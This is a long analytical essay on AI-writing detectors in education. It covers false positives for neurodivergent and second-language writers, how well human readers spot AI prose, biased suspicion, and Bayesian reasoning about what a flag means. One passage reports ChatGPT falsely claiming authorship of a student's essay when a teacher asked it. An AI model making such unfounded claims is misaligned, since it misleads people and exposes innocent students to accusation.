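
The idea that autistic people write formally comes partly from diagnostic guides, which describe autistic language with words such as "rigid", "repetitive" and "pedantic". As Chambers and Kelley point out, most research on these traits concerns children and speech, so it is a weak basis for predicting how an autistic adult writes an essay. Oldham cites a student newspaper's report that detectors at the University of York flagged neurodivergent students who were carefully using academic language. If the report is right, the detectors may have flagged these students for writing in the style their lecturers advised.

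Uneven performance should have little effect on a detector's result, because the detector scores each text separately, but it matters when a teacher compares a text with the student's earlier work. A student with ADHD might write one essay over a month with a mentor's help and the next in a single night, and the better essay could look like someone else's work. A dyslexic student's typed essay could also look like someone else's work when compared with a handwritten one.

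Assistive software could affect both kinds of judgement. Accepting many word-prediction suggestions may lower a text's perplexity. Dictation could raise or lower a score, because it loosens the sentences but tidies the spelling. Students can't be expected to avoid these tools just to lower a score. *K-12 Education Technology, Including AI* (2026), from NCLD, an American charity for people with learning disabilities, notes that many disabled students depend on assistive technology to take part in lessons at all.

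Using software to correct spelling and grammar seems fairly unlikely to get a writer flagged. Davalos and Yin found that Grammarly's spelling and grammar suggestions barely changed detectors' scores. But when they used Grammarly to "improve" an essay or make it sound academic, the result went from 100% human to 100% AI. Saha and colleagues' test of Grammarly on peer reviews also suggests that accepting its corrections is low-risk, at least with Pangram. A dyslexic student who only corrects errors may therefore run little risk of being flagged, but having the software rewrite a paragraph may greatly increase that risk.

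Some of these students will have permission to use AI. Sidorkin (2025) reports in *AI as an Academic Accommodation for Students with Disabilities* that a few universities now allow, or are trying out, generative AI as an official adjustment for disability. In Britain, the government's Disabled Students' Allowance can pay for writing software that includes AI features. A detector could correctly flag such a student's essay even though the student broke no rule. Oldham cites research in which disabled students said they feared accusations for using tools they had been encouraged to use.

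Heavy revision is one possible reason that writers with OCD might be wrongly flagged, because some of them reread and rewrite a sentence many times before it feels right. A University of Michigan student with OCD and anxiety is suing over a similar claim, alleging that instructors mistook symptoms of her disability for signs of AI (The Independent, *University of Michigan student accused of using AI for college papers sues*). The nearest test is Park and colleagues' comparison of manuscripts before and after professional editing. Editing raised some detectors' scores and lowered others', and the change was large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13 detectors. Correcting someone else's English is quite different from being unable to stop revising your own, so it is uncertain whether heavy revision by people with OCD would raise or lower their scores.

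Many deaf people learn a sign language first and English second. Their written English may share some features with other second-language writing, and the same detectors may wrongly flag it as AI-generated. But deaf writers differ greatly in how and when they learned English, so the error rates for essays by Chinese learners don't reliably predict how often detectors will wrongly flag deaf writers' work.

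### Groups with no data

No published study seems to give a false positive rate for writers with ADHD, dyslexia or OCD, for deaf writers, or for people who use dictation or word prediction. Nor does any seem to report how often the commercial detectors that schools buy wrongly flag autistic writers. Turnitin told Davalos and Yin that it does not train its detector specifically on neurodivergent students' writing and has no access to medical histories, so it can't check its results by diagnosis.

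General tests of detector bias don't necessarily measure how often disabled or neurodivergent writers are wrongly flagged. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four open detectors on more than 200,000 samples and found consistent differences between groups. It sorted the samples into seven categories (demographics, age, school grade, dialect, formality, political leaning and topic), but disability was not a category of its own.

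Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, approaches the problem mathematically. Imagine all the texts that a particular student might write and all the texts that an AI might write for the same task. The total variation distance between them is 0 if the two sets of possibilities are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For any detector that judges from the text alone:

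false positive rate for that student ≥ sensitivity − total variation distance

If the distance is 0.7 and the detector catches 90% of AI texts, it must wrongly flag at least 20% of that student's honest work. Better software can't avoid this, because an AI could equally well have written some of the student's texts. A teacher who knew the student's usual range could make allowances, but the teacher usually doesn't know it.

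The argument shows that some students could face a high error rate, but not how many or whether they are disabled. If the distance for a student is 0.99, then under the formula a detector could catch 90% of AI texts without ever flagging that student. Only measurements of real writing can show whether dyslexic or autistic students could face a high error rate.

Researchers would not need an enormous study to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between false-positive rates of 1% and 10%. They would need 100 to 150 essays from each group, and that gap is far smaller than the one Liang and colleagues found for second-language writers in 2023. For the same chance of detecting a gap between 1.2% and 1.7%, they would need about 9,000 essays from each group. A large university could probably run the smaller study on essays written before ChatGPT, with the consent of former students who had a confirmed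 diagnosis.

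## Can human readers recognise AI writing, and whom do they suspect?

JCQ trusts teachers more than detectors, and many accusations start when a teacher reads an essay and feels that something is wrong. Researchers have tested this intuition by asking people to tell human texts from AI texts. Most people do little better than chance, but a few do very well.

### Most readers are close to guessing

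In six experiments published in 2023, Jakesch and colleagues asked 4,600 people to recognise AI-written self-presentations. They were right 50% to 52% of the time, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). They relied on cues that sounded sensible but didn't work, and *LLM or Human?* (2026) notes that they took personal pronouns as a sign of a human author. Fleckenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that teachers did little better with student essays. In an older experiment with GPT-3, a model from before ChatGPT, training raised people's accuracy only to about 55%.

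More recent averages are not much higher. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and early 2026. Average accuracy was 58% across the studies of application statements, academic manuscripts and essays. In one of the 30 studies, 60 trainee teachers judged essays in the style of 17-year-old pupils and were right 49.9% of the time. In another, 63 university lecturers read excerpts resembling German academic writing. They recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, so they wrongly suspected more than a third of the human texts.

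Ramos concludes that people are generally unreliable at recognising AI writing, which is fair on average. But the review's method makes skilled readers hard to detect, because it calculates the uncertainty of each result from the number of readers and ignores how many texts each of them judged. Two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy course identified AI-generated statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Because there were only two of them, the review's method can't distinguish their results from guessing, however many statements they read.

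In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements about news texts and, on average, rated the AI and human texts almost identically. Those who said they were familiar with fake news were better at telling them apart.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports the test closest to a real decision. Five admissions officers each read up to 100 essays submitted to their own programme and rated how likely it was that AI had written each one. GPTZero had classified about half of the essays as AI-written. Given one random essay from that half and one from the rest, the officers would have found the first more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But GPTZero had not flagged about a third of the essays that the officers thought were probably AI-written. The researchers had no independent record of who wrote each essay, so they could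 only measure how often the officers agreed with GPTZero.

The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for essay quality and GPTZero's result. GPTZero's result had no detectable effect of its own on the marks. An honest applicant whose essay looked machine-written would therefore probably have lost about as many marks as one who had used a chatbot.

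### People who use chatbots every day

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found readers who did far better than this. They took 150 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words from American newspapers and magazines, and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro write a counterpart to each with the same title. The readers, all native English speakers hired through a freelancing site, judged the articles in batches of 60. For one batch the researchers paraphrased the AI articles, and for another they gave the model a list of AI habits to avoid. Nobody trained the readers or told them which answers were right.

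Nine people read the first batch. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human articles, so they could barely tell the two apart. The five who often used them identified 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly suspected 3.3% of the human ones. The two groups' average confidence was similar, at 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5, so a teacher's confidence is a poor guide to whether the teacher is right.

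Only the five experienced readers went on to the other four batches. These are their results for all 300 articles:

| Reader | AI articles recognised | Human articles wrongly called AI | Wrongly called AI in the reader's worst batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 23.3% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| Majority vote of the five | 99.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

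People usually quote the bottom row, which shows that the five readers voting together misjudged one article out of 300. But a student normally faces one teacher, and the individual results are much less reassuring. Reader 2 wrongly suspected nine of the 30 human articles in one batch. Reader 3 recognised none of the 30 AI articles generated to hide the model's habits. The vote worked well because the five readers noticed different things and seldom made the same mistakes. A school could copy this by having several experienced readers judge a disputed essay separately, but it would first need to find such readers.

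The sample of five was also small. The researchers began with five people of mixed experience, one of whom scored almost perfectly, and then recruited four more with a background similar to that person's. All four did well, which is good evidence that experience matters, but not of how many frequent chatbot users could do the same.

### What each group noticed

The inexperienced readers took unusual or "fancy" words as a sign of AI. They thought people were more likely than AI to write grammatically correct sentences. They also attributed almost anything in a neutral tone to AI, which led to many of their false accusations. Careful student essays are often neutral in tone and full of unusual words.

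The experienced readers knew which words chatbots overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25% and originality in 24%. They also noticed quotations that sounded too much like the surrounding article. One reader paid attention to the names of people in the articles, which was a useful clue because 63% of the GPT-4o articles included an Emily or a Sarah. With o1-pro, the readers looked more for signs of a human writer, such as repeating "says" where a chatbot would vary it with "notes" and "explains".

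These cues still misled them sometimes. When they wrongly suspected an article written by a human, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

### Would it work on student essays?

Russell and colleagues make no claim about other kinds of writing, and their readers might not do as well with coursework. Professional journalists wrote the human articles in the study, and editors checked them. Few essays contain interviews or invented people with names like Emily, so readers would lose some of their best clues. Other clues, such as perfect grammar and stock phrases, could lead them to suspect dyslexic students and second-language writers.

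A teacher knows things that the readers in the tests above did not, such as what the class covered and how the student talks about it. The tests may therefore understate how well a teacher who knows the student can recognise AI writing.

No study in 2026 seems to have repeated the experiment to measure how well people recognise text from current models. The readers' average confidence fell when they moved from GPT-4o to o1-pro, and again when the text was meant to hide the model's habits, which suggests that the task gets harder. But AI prose can still be distinguished from human prose, at least by another model. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that Gemini 4 Carbon, with simple instructions and no special training, recognised 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones.

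Even if a chatbot can judge a text's features, it normally can't see other users' conversations, so its saying that it wrote an essay is no evidence that the student used it. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) quotes a student on Reddit whose teacher asked ChatGPT whether it had written the student's essay. ChatGPT said yes, and the student had to explain to several teachers and school board members why that proved nothing.

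*Beyond Detection* (2026) argues that teachers and students should learn to recognise AI text as a core skill. That would make sense if a short course could teach it, but Russell's readers had learned through long practice with chatbots, and training with GPT-3 produced only a modest gain.

### Invented freelancers

If readers often guess, their idea of who uses AI may influence the guess. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) tested this with invented freelance writers. In each of three online experiments, American adults saw four profiles, each with a name, a photo and a press release of 300 to 400 words. They rated how likely each freelancer was to have used AI, how good the writing was, and how likely they would be to hire the person. The first experiment compared men with women, the second Black men with White men, and the third men with East Asian names,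 such as Jun Liu, with White American men.

People had written all the press releases. To make half of them sound more like AI, the researchers made three sentences wordier and swapped common words for rarer ones, so that "friendly villagers" became "affable villagers". Every participant saw both groups in both styles.

| Experiment | Usable participants | Share judged AI-generated | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
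| Gender | 334 | Men 42.2%, women 35.3% | 0.037 |
| Race | 334 | White 40.2%, Black 37.2% | 0.405 |
| Nationality | 272 | East Asian 42.0%, White American 35.1% | 0.029 |

No chatbot had written any of the press releases, so all of these judgements were false positives. Participants knew that the freelancers might have used AI, which probably made them more suspicious than ordinary readers.

The differences between groups were small. Participants suspected men more than women only when the style was wordy. The researchers had predicted this result and the one for nationality. They had also predicted that participants would suspect White men more than Black men, but found no significant difference. The two positive results are fairly weak, because neither has a p-value below about 0.017, the threshold that a common correction for three comparisons would require.

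The nationality result also lost its statistical significance (p = 0.261) in a fuller analysis that included writing style. Style cannot explain the gap, because participants saw both groups equally often in each style. But the fuller analysis also let the gap vary between the two styles, so depending on how the researchers coded the groups, the figure for nationality may describe only one style and rest on half the ratings. These results don't establish whether the gap is real or due to chance.

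The relationship between suspicion and the other ratings was much stronger. Participants who saw no sign of AI put their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at about 70 to 80 out of 100, while those who strongly suspected AI put it at about 40 and also gave lower quality ratings. For a given level of suspicion, participants treated all the groups alike, so a group would lose out overall only if people suspected it more often. Kadoma and colleagues varied the names and styles but could not assign suspicion, so some participants may have disliked a press release first and suspected AI afterwards.

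### College applicants and American teenagers

*Nationality, Race, and Ethnicity Biases in and Consequences of Detecting AI-Generated Self-Presentations* (Chu, Men and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which a nationally representative sample of 644 Americans judged college applications. Writing style had the largest influence on whether participants thought an applicant had used AI. Participants were also more likely to suspect international students, especially when the statement had features that sounded like AI, so the same statement could hurt an international applicant more than an American one.

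Participants were more likely to judge Asian and Hispanic applicants to be AI users when the application labelled them as domestic rather than international students. This was surprising because, if suspicion of foreigners and suspicion of ethnic minorities simply added up, the international label should have increased suspicion of these applicants. Chu and colleagues suggest that racial stereotypes interact with judgements about AI. The stereotype of Asian Americans as good with technology, which Kadoma and colleagues mention as a possible reason for their own result, might explain the finding for Asian applicants, but not for Hispanic applicants.

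Participants who thought an applicant had used AI also judged that person less competent, less sociable and less moral, and expected them to be less successful. A teacher who forms a similar impression of a student may be slower to believe the student's explanation.

Both experiments controlled the writing, which doesn't happen in real life. In a 2024 survey by Common Sense Media, an American charity that studies children's use of technology, Black teenagers were about twice as likely as white and Latino teenagers to report that a teacher had wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated. The difference is large and worrying, but self-reports can't establish that the accusations were false. Some students who used AI will deny it even in a survey, and others may sincerely think the help they got didn't count.

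The survey also can't show why the rates differed. Black students may attend schools that use detectors more often, teachers may check their work more closely, or teachers may be less willing to believe them. These explanations call for different remedies. Kadoma and colleagues' finding of no racial difference doesn't contradict the survey, because strangers reading press releases are a poor substitute for teachers who have known a student for months. Results for race also vary with the setting. In *A Sociological Turing Test*, an experiment with 1,165 people, members of dominant groups were more likely to mistake minority-group members' social media accounts for bots, and members of some minority groups did the same to each other.

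### Formal English from Kenya and Nigeria

African writers have raised a different objection, about style rather than the writer's name. The Kenyan writer marcusolang, in *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, admits to sharing several of the chatbot's habits, including balanced sentences and frequent transitional phrases, semicolons and dashes. But marcusolang says accusers have the order backwards, because ChatGPT "writes like the millions of us" who learned these habits at school. In 2024, after the American investor Paul Graham treated the word "delve" in an email as a sign of ChatGPT, Nigerians similarly replied that it was an ordinary word in their formal English.

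There is good evidence that elaborate wording can make readers suspect AI. Inexperienced readers in Russell's study associated neutral, elaborate prose with machines, and Kadoma and colleagues raised suspicion just by putting longer words into text that people had written. Someone whose school rewarded such words would face the same suspicion. No study seems to report how often readers or detectors misjudge essays by Kenyan or Nigerian students, many of whom have used English at school from an early age.

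The dispute intensified sharply in 2026 because of literary prizes. In May, readers accused Jamir Nazir, the Caribbean regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, of using AI. The organisers examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and were satisfied that AI had not written any of the winning stories, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026). Nazir went on to win the overall prize. In October, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing, and The Atlantic then reported that Pangram had labelled all of the winning story except a quoted poem as AI-generated. Mutsaka's *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (2026) reports that the organisers cleared Kundizeza in November after interviews and an analysis of the drafts' metadata.

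Some critics treated the content of these stories as evidence, too. In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, Kejera (2026) reports that commentators said prizes favour postcolonial fiction so formulaic that a bot could write it, and that someone in the Caine case cited outsiders' stereotypes about Africa in the story as support for the accusation. Kejera, whom the Commonwealth judges shortlisted in 2020, reread every winning story since 2012 and found shared trends but no formula. This is one writer's reading, and not a neutral one. Clichés about Africa are weak evidence of AI use because people wrote many of them before chatbots existed.

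These cases can't show whether accusers single out Black writers. Bartlett reports in *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) that the Caine case raised questions about racial bias. According to Pan African Review's *AI learned from human writers. Now human writers are on trial*, the novelist Falade, whose agents withdrew a manuscript after it drew an offer of more than $2 million at auction, also blames racial bias and denies using AI. But a fair comparison would require the same checks on winners of prizes that mostly go to white writers. Kejera also reports that somebody ran all the winning Commonwealth stories since 2012 through Pangram and it found signs of AI in only three, which counts against the idea that it mistakes postcolonial fiction in general for machine prose.

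### Changing one's style to avoid suspicion

Honest writers who expect suspicion can defend themselves by avoiding the style that attracts it, but there is little evidence on how many do. The trainee teacher Moira Olmsted changed her style after a detector flagged her work. Kadoma and colleagues predict that students will alter their style to look less like AI, but they didn't test this. In the Reddit discussions that *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* covers, students talked about detectors significantly more often than teachers did, and many feared a false flag that hadn't happened yet. That fear gives them a motive to change how they write, but it doesn't show what they changed.

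The use of "delve" on podcasts later fell, possibly because speakers were avoiding the word, though they may just have grown tired of it. No study seems to have counted how many students have given up particular words, dashes or semicolons for this reason.

The defence may not work well, either. Dropping "delve" and "crucial" should help with readers who look for those words. But when Russell and colleagues told o1-pro to avoid such vocabulary, the experienced readers relied less on vocabulary and found other clues. Deliberate mistakes could help or hurt, because some of Kadoma and colleagues' participants thought errors were a sign of a human writer and others thought they were a sign of AI. Plainer vocabulary even made the detectors of March 2023 more likely to flag a text.

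A student who writes more plainly to avoid suspicion may lose marks for vocabulary, and a multilingual student who does so gives up formal English that took years to learn. The change can also raise suspicion, because a teacher who compares the new essay with last year's work will find that the student's style has changed.

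## How likely is it that a flagged writer cheated?

Testers measure a detector's error rates on texts whose authorship they already know. A misconduct panel has the detector's result and wants to know who wrote the text. To estimate this, it needs both the error rates and the base rate, which is the share of all submitted texts that break the rules on AI.

### Working it out in counts

Suppose that out of 1,000 essays, AI wrote 100, against the rules, and students wrote the other 900. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% would flag 80 of the AI essays. If its false positive rate is 1%, it would also flag nine of the honest ones. Of the 89 flagged essays, 80 would be AI-written, so a flagged writer would have about a 90% chance of having cheated.

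Suppose the same detector wrongly flags 10% of honest essays by one group of writers, who cheat no more often than anyone else. Among 1,000 of the group's essays, it flags 80 AI essays and 90 honest ones. Only 80 of the 170 flags, or 47%, are correct. A panel that treats every flag as proof of cheating would therefore be wrong about more than half of the flagged writers in this group.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate:

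probability of cheating, given a flag = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

With the sensitivity kept at 80%, it gives these results:

| Share of essays that AI wrote | False positive rate 10% | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 45% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 47% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 89% | 99% | 99.99% |

When cheating is rare, even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms, as people who object to detectors often point out. The left-hand column shows how serious this can be. The objection is much weaker if half the class is cheating, and it almost disappears if the false positive rate really is 1 in 10,000. At that rate, most flags would be wrong only if fewer than one essay in 8,000 were AI-written. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) considers a weaker detector, which catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. About 16% of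 its flags are right when AI wrote 1% of the essays, and 95% are right when AI wrote half.

Some commercial detectors have achieved false positive rates close to 1 in 10,000 on certain kinds of text, but the rate depends on what the school counts as a flag. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Pangram labelled about 0.1% of the essays submitted in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, as "AI", but it labelled 2.8% as either "AI" or "mixed". If 10% of essays involved cheating and the detector flagged 80% of those, a flag would be right 99% of the time under the narrow definition and 76% of the time under the broad one. The broad definition would also catch more cheats, which would raise the 76% a little.

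These calculations also assume that any AI-written text breaks the rules. Suppose the course lets students use AI to improve their prose, and 300 of the 900 honest students do so. When Karr and colleagues had a chatbot rewrite human-written abstracts, GPTZero flagged about 38% of the results. At that rate, it would flag 114 of these 300 essays. It would also flag six of the other 600 honest essays, since its false positive rate on unaided writing is still 1%. Only 80 of the 200 flagged students would then have broken a rule.

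### How common is cheating with AI?

The best British estimate of AI cheating comes from *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025), which surveyed undergraduates in August 2024. When asked directly, 8.9% said they had used AI to cheat in the past year, and another 9.4% said they had used it but didn't know whether it was cheating.

Newton also used a list experiment, which lets people answer without admitting anything. One group saw six harmless statements, such as "I wear glasses or contact lenses for reading", and reported only how many were true. A second group saw the same six plus a statement about using AI to cheat. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who had cheated. It came to 21.9%, but with about 600 people in each group, the true figure could plausibly be from 9% to 35%.

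The students also disagreed about what counts as cheating. One student with dyslexia had AI turn their own notes and ideas into first drafts, which they then edited, and called this cheating. Another had ChatGPT write an essay plan and said this was not cheating. A university might well disagree with both students.

An American survey of more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 research universities, taken in spring 2024, found less cheating. Igor Chirikov, who led the study, said in a University of California interview that at least 9% of students who used AI had used it to cheat. About two-thirds of respondents used AI, so that is roughly 6% of all respondents. Among daily users, the figure was 26%. Chirikov said the survey already felt as if it came "from a past life" and called the numbers conservative.

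In Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students' GenAI misuse* (2026), Chan and Brownell criticise that study for asking only about AI-generated content that students submitted as their own, which missed students who used AI to answer multiple-choice questions. This matters less for essays. Their other objection, that AI models improved greatly between the survey and its publication in May 2026, applies to essays too.

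More recent figures show how much the answer depends on what a course bans. Nearly all the British students surveyed by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI, 2026) used AI in some way for assessed work, but according to The Decoder, a technology news site, 12% put AI-generated text directly into that work, up from 3% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. A quarter edited AI-generated text before submitting it. On a course that bans all generated text, many of that quarter would be cheating too.

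All these surveys measure the share of students who cheat, but the base rate in Bayes' rule should be the share of essays that involve cheating. If 22% of students cheat during a year, but each of them cheats on only one essay in ten, the base rate per essay is 2.2%. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, 64% of flagged essays would involve cheating, compared with 96% if the same students cheated on every essay.

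The admissions study is unusual in reporting results both per essay and per applicant. In 2025, GPTZero confidently labelled 29% of the essays as AI-written, and 56% of applicants had at least one essay with that label. The applicants were competing for places on a master's programme, so they may have behaved differently from students writing weekly coursework. They had also signed a statement that they hadn't used AI.

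The base rate to put into the formula therefore depends on the setting, and it is lower when the offence is defined more narrowly. A few per cent is reasonable for a course where students have little reason to cheat, and a third or more for some unsupervised, high-stakes writing. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), which develops exercises designed to reveal students who copy from chatbots, uses base rates of 1% and 5% for "sustained blind copying" and warns against converting survey figures for general AI misuse into a rate for that behaviour.

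### Does an unknown base rate make a flag worthless?

Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) argue in *Heads we win, tails you lose* that a detector's score can never show, on the balance of probabilities, that AI wrote a paper. All seven work in Australian education, several of them on academic integrity. They imagine a detector that catches 90% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If AI wrote 300 of 1,000 papers, 97.5% of the flags are right. If it wrote 100, 90.9% are right, and if it wrote ten, 47.6% are. Since nobody knows how many papers AI wrote, they argue, nobody can know how likely it is that a flagged paper is AI-written.

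Their arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A panel applying that standard needs good reason to think the base rate is high enough, not its exact value. With their imaginary detector, a flag is more likely right than wrong whenever AI wrote more than about 1.1% of the papers, and most of the estimates suggest a higher rate. But for a group whose false positive rate is 10%, the base rate would have to be above 10%, and then the uncertainty about it matters a great deal.

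A university can also reduce the uncertainty by counting how many texts its detector flags. The share of all submissions that are falsely flagged can't exceed the false positive rate. In the admissions study, GPTZero gave its confident "AI" label to 0.1% to 0.3% of essays in the years before ChatGPT and to 29.4% in 2025. If the false positive rate was still at most 0.3% in 2025, at most about 1% of that year's flags were wrong.

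Bassett and colleagues object that the false positive rate may have changed. Developers test detectors on essays from before ChatGPT, and students may have started to write more like AI since then. This objection is serious, and there is little data to answer it. But GPTZero's false positive rate would have had to rise nearly fiftyfold in three years to explain even half of the 2025 flags.

The calculation also gives only an average for the programme, and Garland shows that the error rate can differ from one student to another. If nobody has measured the rate for a student's group, as with dyslexic writers, the panel has to allow for the possibility that it is higher.

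### From a change in style to a probability

The same method works for a teacher who notices that an essay doesn't sound like the student. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 60% of students who cheat show a marked change in style, and so do 20% of honest students. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3, meaning that the change is three times as probable if the student cheated. To use it, write the starting probability as odds and multiply:

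odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose 10% of students cheat, and 60% of cheats and 20% of honest students show a change in writing style. Among 1,000 students, 60 of the 100 cheats and 180 of the 900 honest students would show the change. Seeing it would raise the probability that a student cheated from 10% to 25%, but three out of four students who showed it would be innocent.

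Some honest students' writing changes more than others', for instance because they are learning English quickly or have just started using dictation software. If 40% of honest students in such a group show a marked change, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and a marked change raises the probability of cheating from 10% to about 14%. A teacher who used the general figure would think the evidence much stronger than it is.

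An unchanged style is evidence that a student didn't cheat. In the original example, it lowers the probability of cheating to about 5%, half the starting figure. Panels rarely hear such evidence, because an essay that sounds like its author doesn't usually prompt an investigation.

Some of the tests on readers and software allow a rough estimate of real likelihood ratios:

| Evidence | Rate in AI-written or swapped texts | Rate in honest texts | Likelihood ratio | A 10% chance becomes |
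|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion by four readers who rarely used chatbots for writing | 57% | 52% | 1.1 | 11% |
| Suspicion by five admissions officers | about 72% | about 33% | 2.1 | 19% |
| A mismatch with about a dozen earlier essays, found by the Danish school software | 90% | about 15% | 6 | 40% |
| Suspicion by five readers who often used chatbots for writing | 93% | 3% | 28 | 76% |

The officers' percentages come from the published results and assume that GPTZero's labels are correct. One of the five officers rated nearly every essay as moderately likely to be human, whoever had written it, so that officer's opinion was almost useless as evidence. The Danish pupils' essays were swapped with other pupils' work, not a chatbot's. None of these figures applies automatically to a teacher reading coursework, but they vary so widely that a suspicion is weak evidence until someone has tested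 the accuracy of the person who holds it.

### Confusing the false positive rate with the chance of innocence

A flagged student's chance of being innocent can be much higher than the detector's false positive rate, which is the share of honest essays it wrongly flags. In the first example, the false positive rate was 1%, but a flagged student's chance of being innocent was nine in 89, or about 10%. With a 10% false positive rate, it was 53%. Bassett and colleagues say that the mistake of treating the two figures as the same seems to be widespread in education.

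Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, and *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false findings in AI-assisted science, also calls it the "transposed conditional". It confuses the chance that an honest student is flagged with the chance that a flagged student is honest. Doctors make the same mistake. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a breast cancer test that detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy women. If 1% of the women tested have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, but some physicians put that figure at 80%, the share of cancers the test detects.

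Critics of detectors can make the opposite mistake by counting only the false flags. In Do's example, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 750 of Vanderbilt University's 75,000 papers. That is a lot of students to accuse, but it doesn't show that most flagged students were innocent. If AI had written a tenth of the papers and the detector caught 80% of those, it would have flagged 6,000 papers correctly and 675 wrongly.

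### Counting the same evidence twice

When two pieces of evidence are independent, a panel can multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose that a detector flags 80% of AI essays and 10% of honest essays by a certain group, and that a teacher suspects the same percentages of each. Each has a likelihood ratio of 8. If their errors are independent, the combined ratio is 64, and a 10% chance of cheating rises to 88%. But if the teacher and the detector both react to the same formal, regular prose, they will tend to flag the same people. If they always agree, the teacher's suspicion adds no information, and the probability stays at the 47% given by the detector alone.

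Real cases usually fall somewhere in between, and it is hard to say where without testing. A teacher who has already seen the detector's score is especially likely to agree with it. Bassett and colleagues describe staff who search a flagged essay for supposed signs of AI, such as dashes or the word "delve". If there are 20 such signs and each appears independently in 10% of honest essays, then 88% of honest essays contain at least one, so finding one is almost no evidence of cheating.

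They make the same objection to running a text through several detectors, which they compare to asking "a group of phrenologists" for a diagnosis. The comparison was fair for the seven detectors of March 2023, which often made the same mistakes, but it doesn't hold for every pair of detectors. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, two detectors both flagged 5,278 human-written web pages, close to the roughly 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Agreement between those two would be extra evidence, at least for web pages. But the same researchers used the commercial version of Pangram only as a check, because its errors were too closely correlated with the open version's to count as a separate opinion.

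Bassett and colleagues then list detector results, stylistic features, changes from past work, missing drafts and several other indicators, and claim that no combination of them can ever make cheating more likely than not. This is mathematically wrong, since three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a 10% chance of cheating to 75%. The claim is much more convincing as a warning about how such cases are usually put together, because accusers rarely know the likelihood ratios and seldom have independent evidence.

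### Checking many essays

A student may submit 40 essays during a degree. If each honest essay has a 1% chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, an honest student's chance of never being flagged is 0.99 to the 40th power, or about 67%. The other 33% of honest students would be falsely flagged at least once.

Errors may not be independent, though, because a student whose natural style resembles AI prose carries it from one essay to the next. If the 1% average came entirely from a tenth of students, each with a 10% chance of a false flag per essay, only about 10% of all students would get a false flag over 40 essays, rather than 33%. But nearly everyone in that tenth would get at least one, and on average they would get four. After one false flag, the chance of another on the student's next essay would be 10%, not 1%, so a second flag could be a coincidence even if a panel might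 think that was out of the question.

How much this happens in practice is uncertain. The admissions study allows one test, because each applicant submitted about five essays. In 2022, Pangram labelled 2.8% of the essays "AI" or "mixed", and 11.9% of applicants had at least one such essay. If the errors were independent, about 13% of applicants would have had one, so there was little sign that errors clustered on particular applicants. These were short essays by applicants to one selective programme, and a longer run of coursework by a more varied group could give a different result.

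### How sure does a panel need to be?

Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, which, expressed as a number, means a probability of guilt above 50%. If a university punished every student with a 51% probability of guilt, almost half of them would be innocent.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that punishing an innocent student is k times as bad as letting a cheat go. If p is the probability of cheating, the expected harm from punishing is k × (1 − p), and the expected harm from doing nothing is p. Punishing does less expected harm only when p is greater than k / (k + 1). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad and 90% if a wrongful punishment is nine times as bad. Most people would say that expelling an innocent student is worse than missing one generated essay, so a severe penalty should require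 a much higher probability than a reduced mark.

Missed cheating still does harm. A chapter published by UPC, a technical university in Barcelona, notes that it affects the whole class, not just one student as a false positive directly does, because students who did the work notice and the norm weakens for everyone. Students also learn less. The Next Web's *'We cannot choose to become idiots'* reports that when Serrano, a professor at Brown University, gave a class a supervised exam, the students showed only about half the knowledge they had appeared to have. This was one class in one term, but it suggests how much unsupervised marks can overstate what students know.

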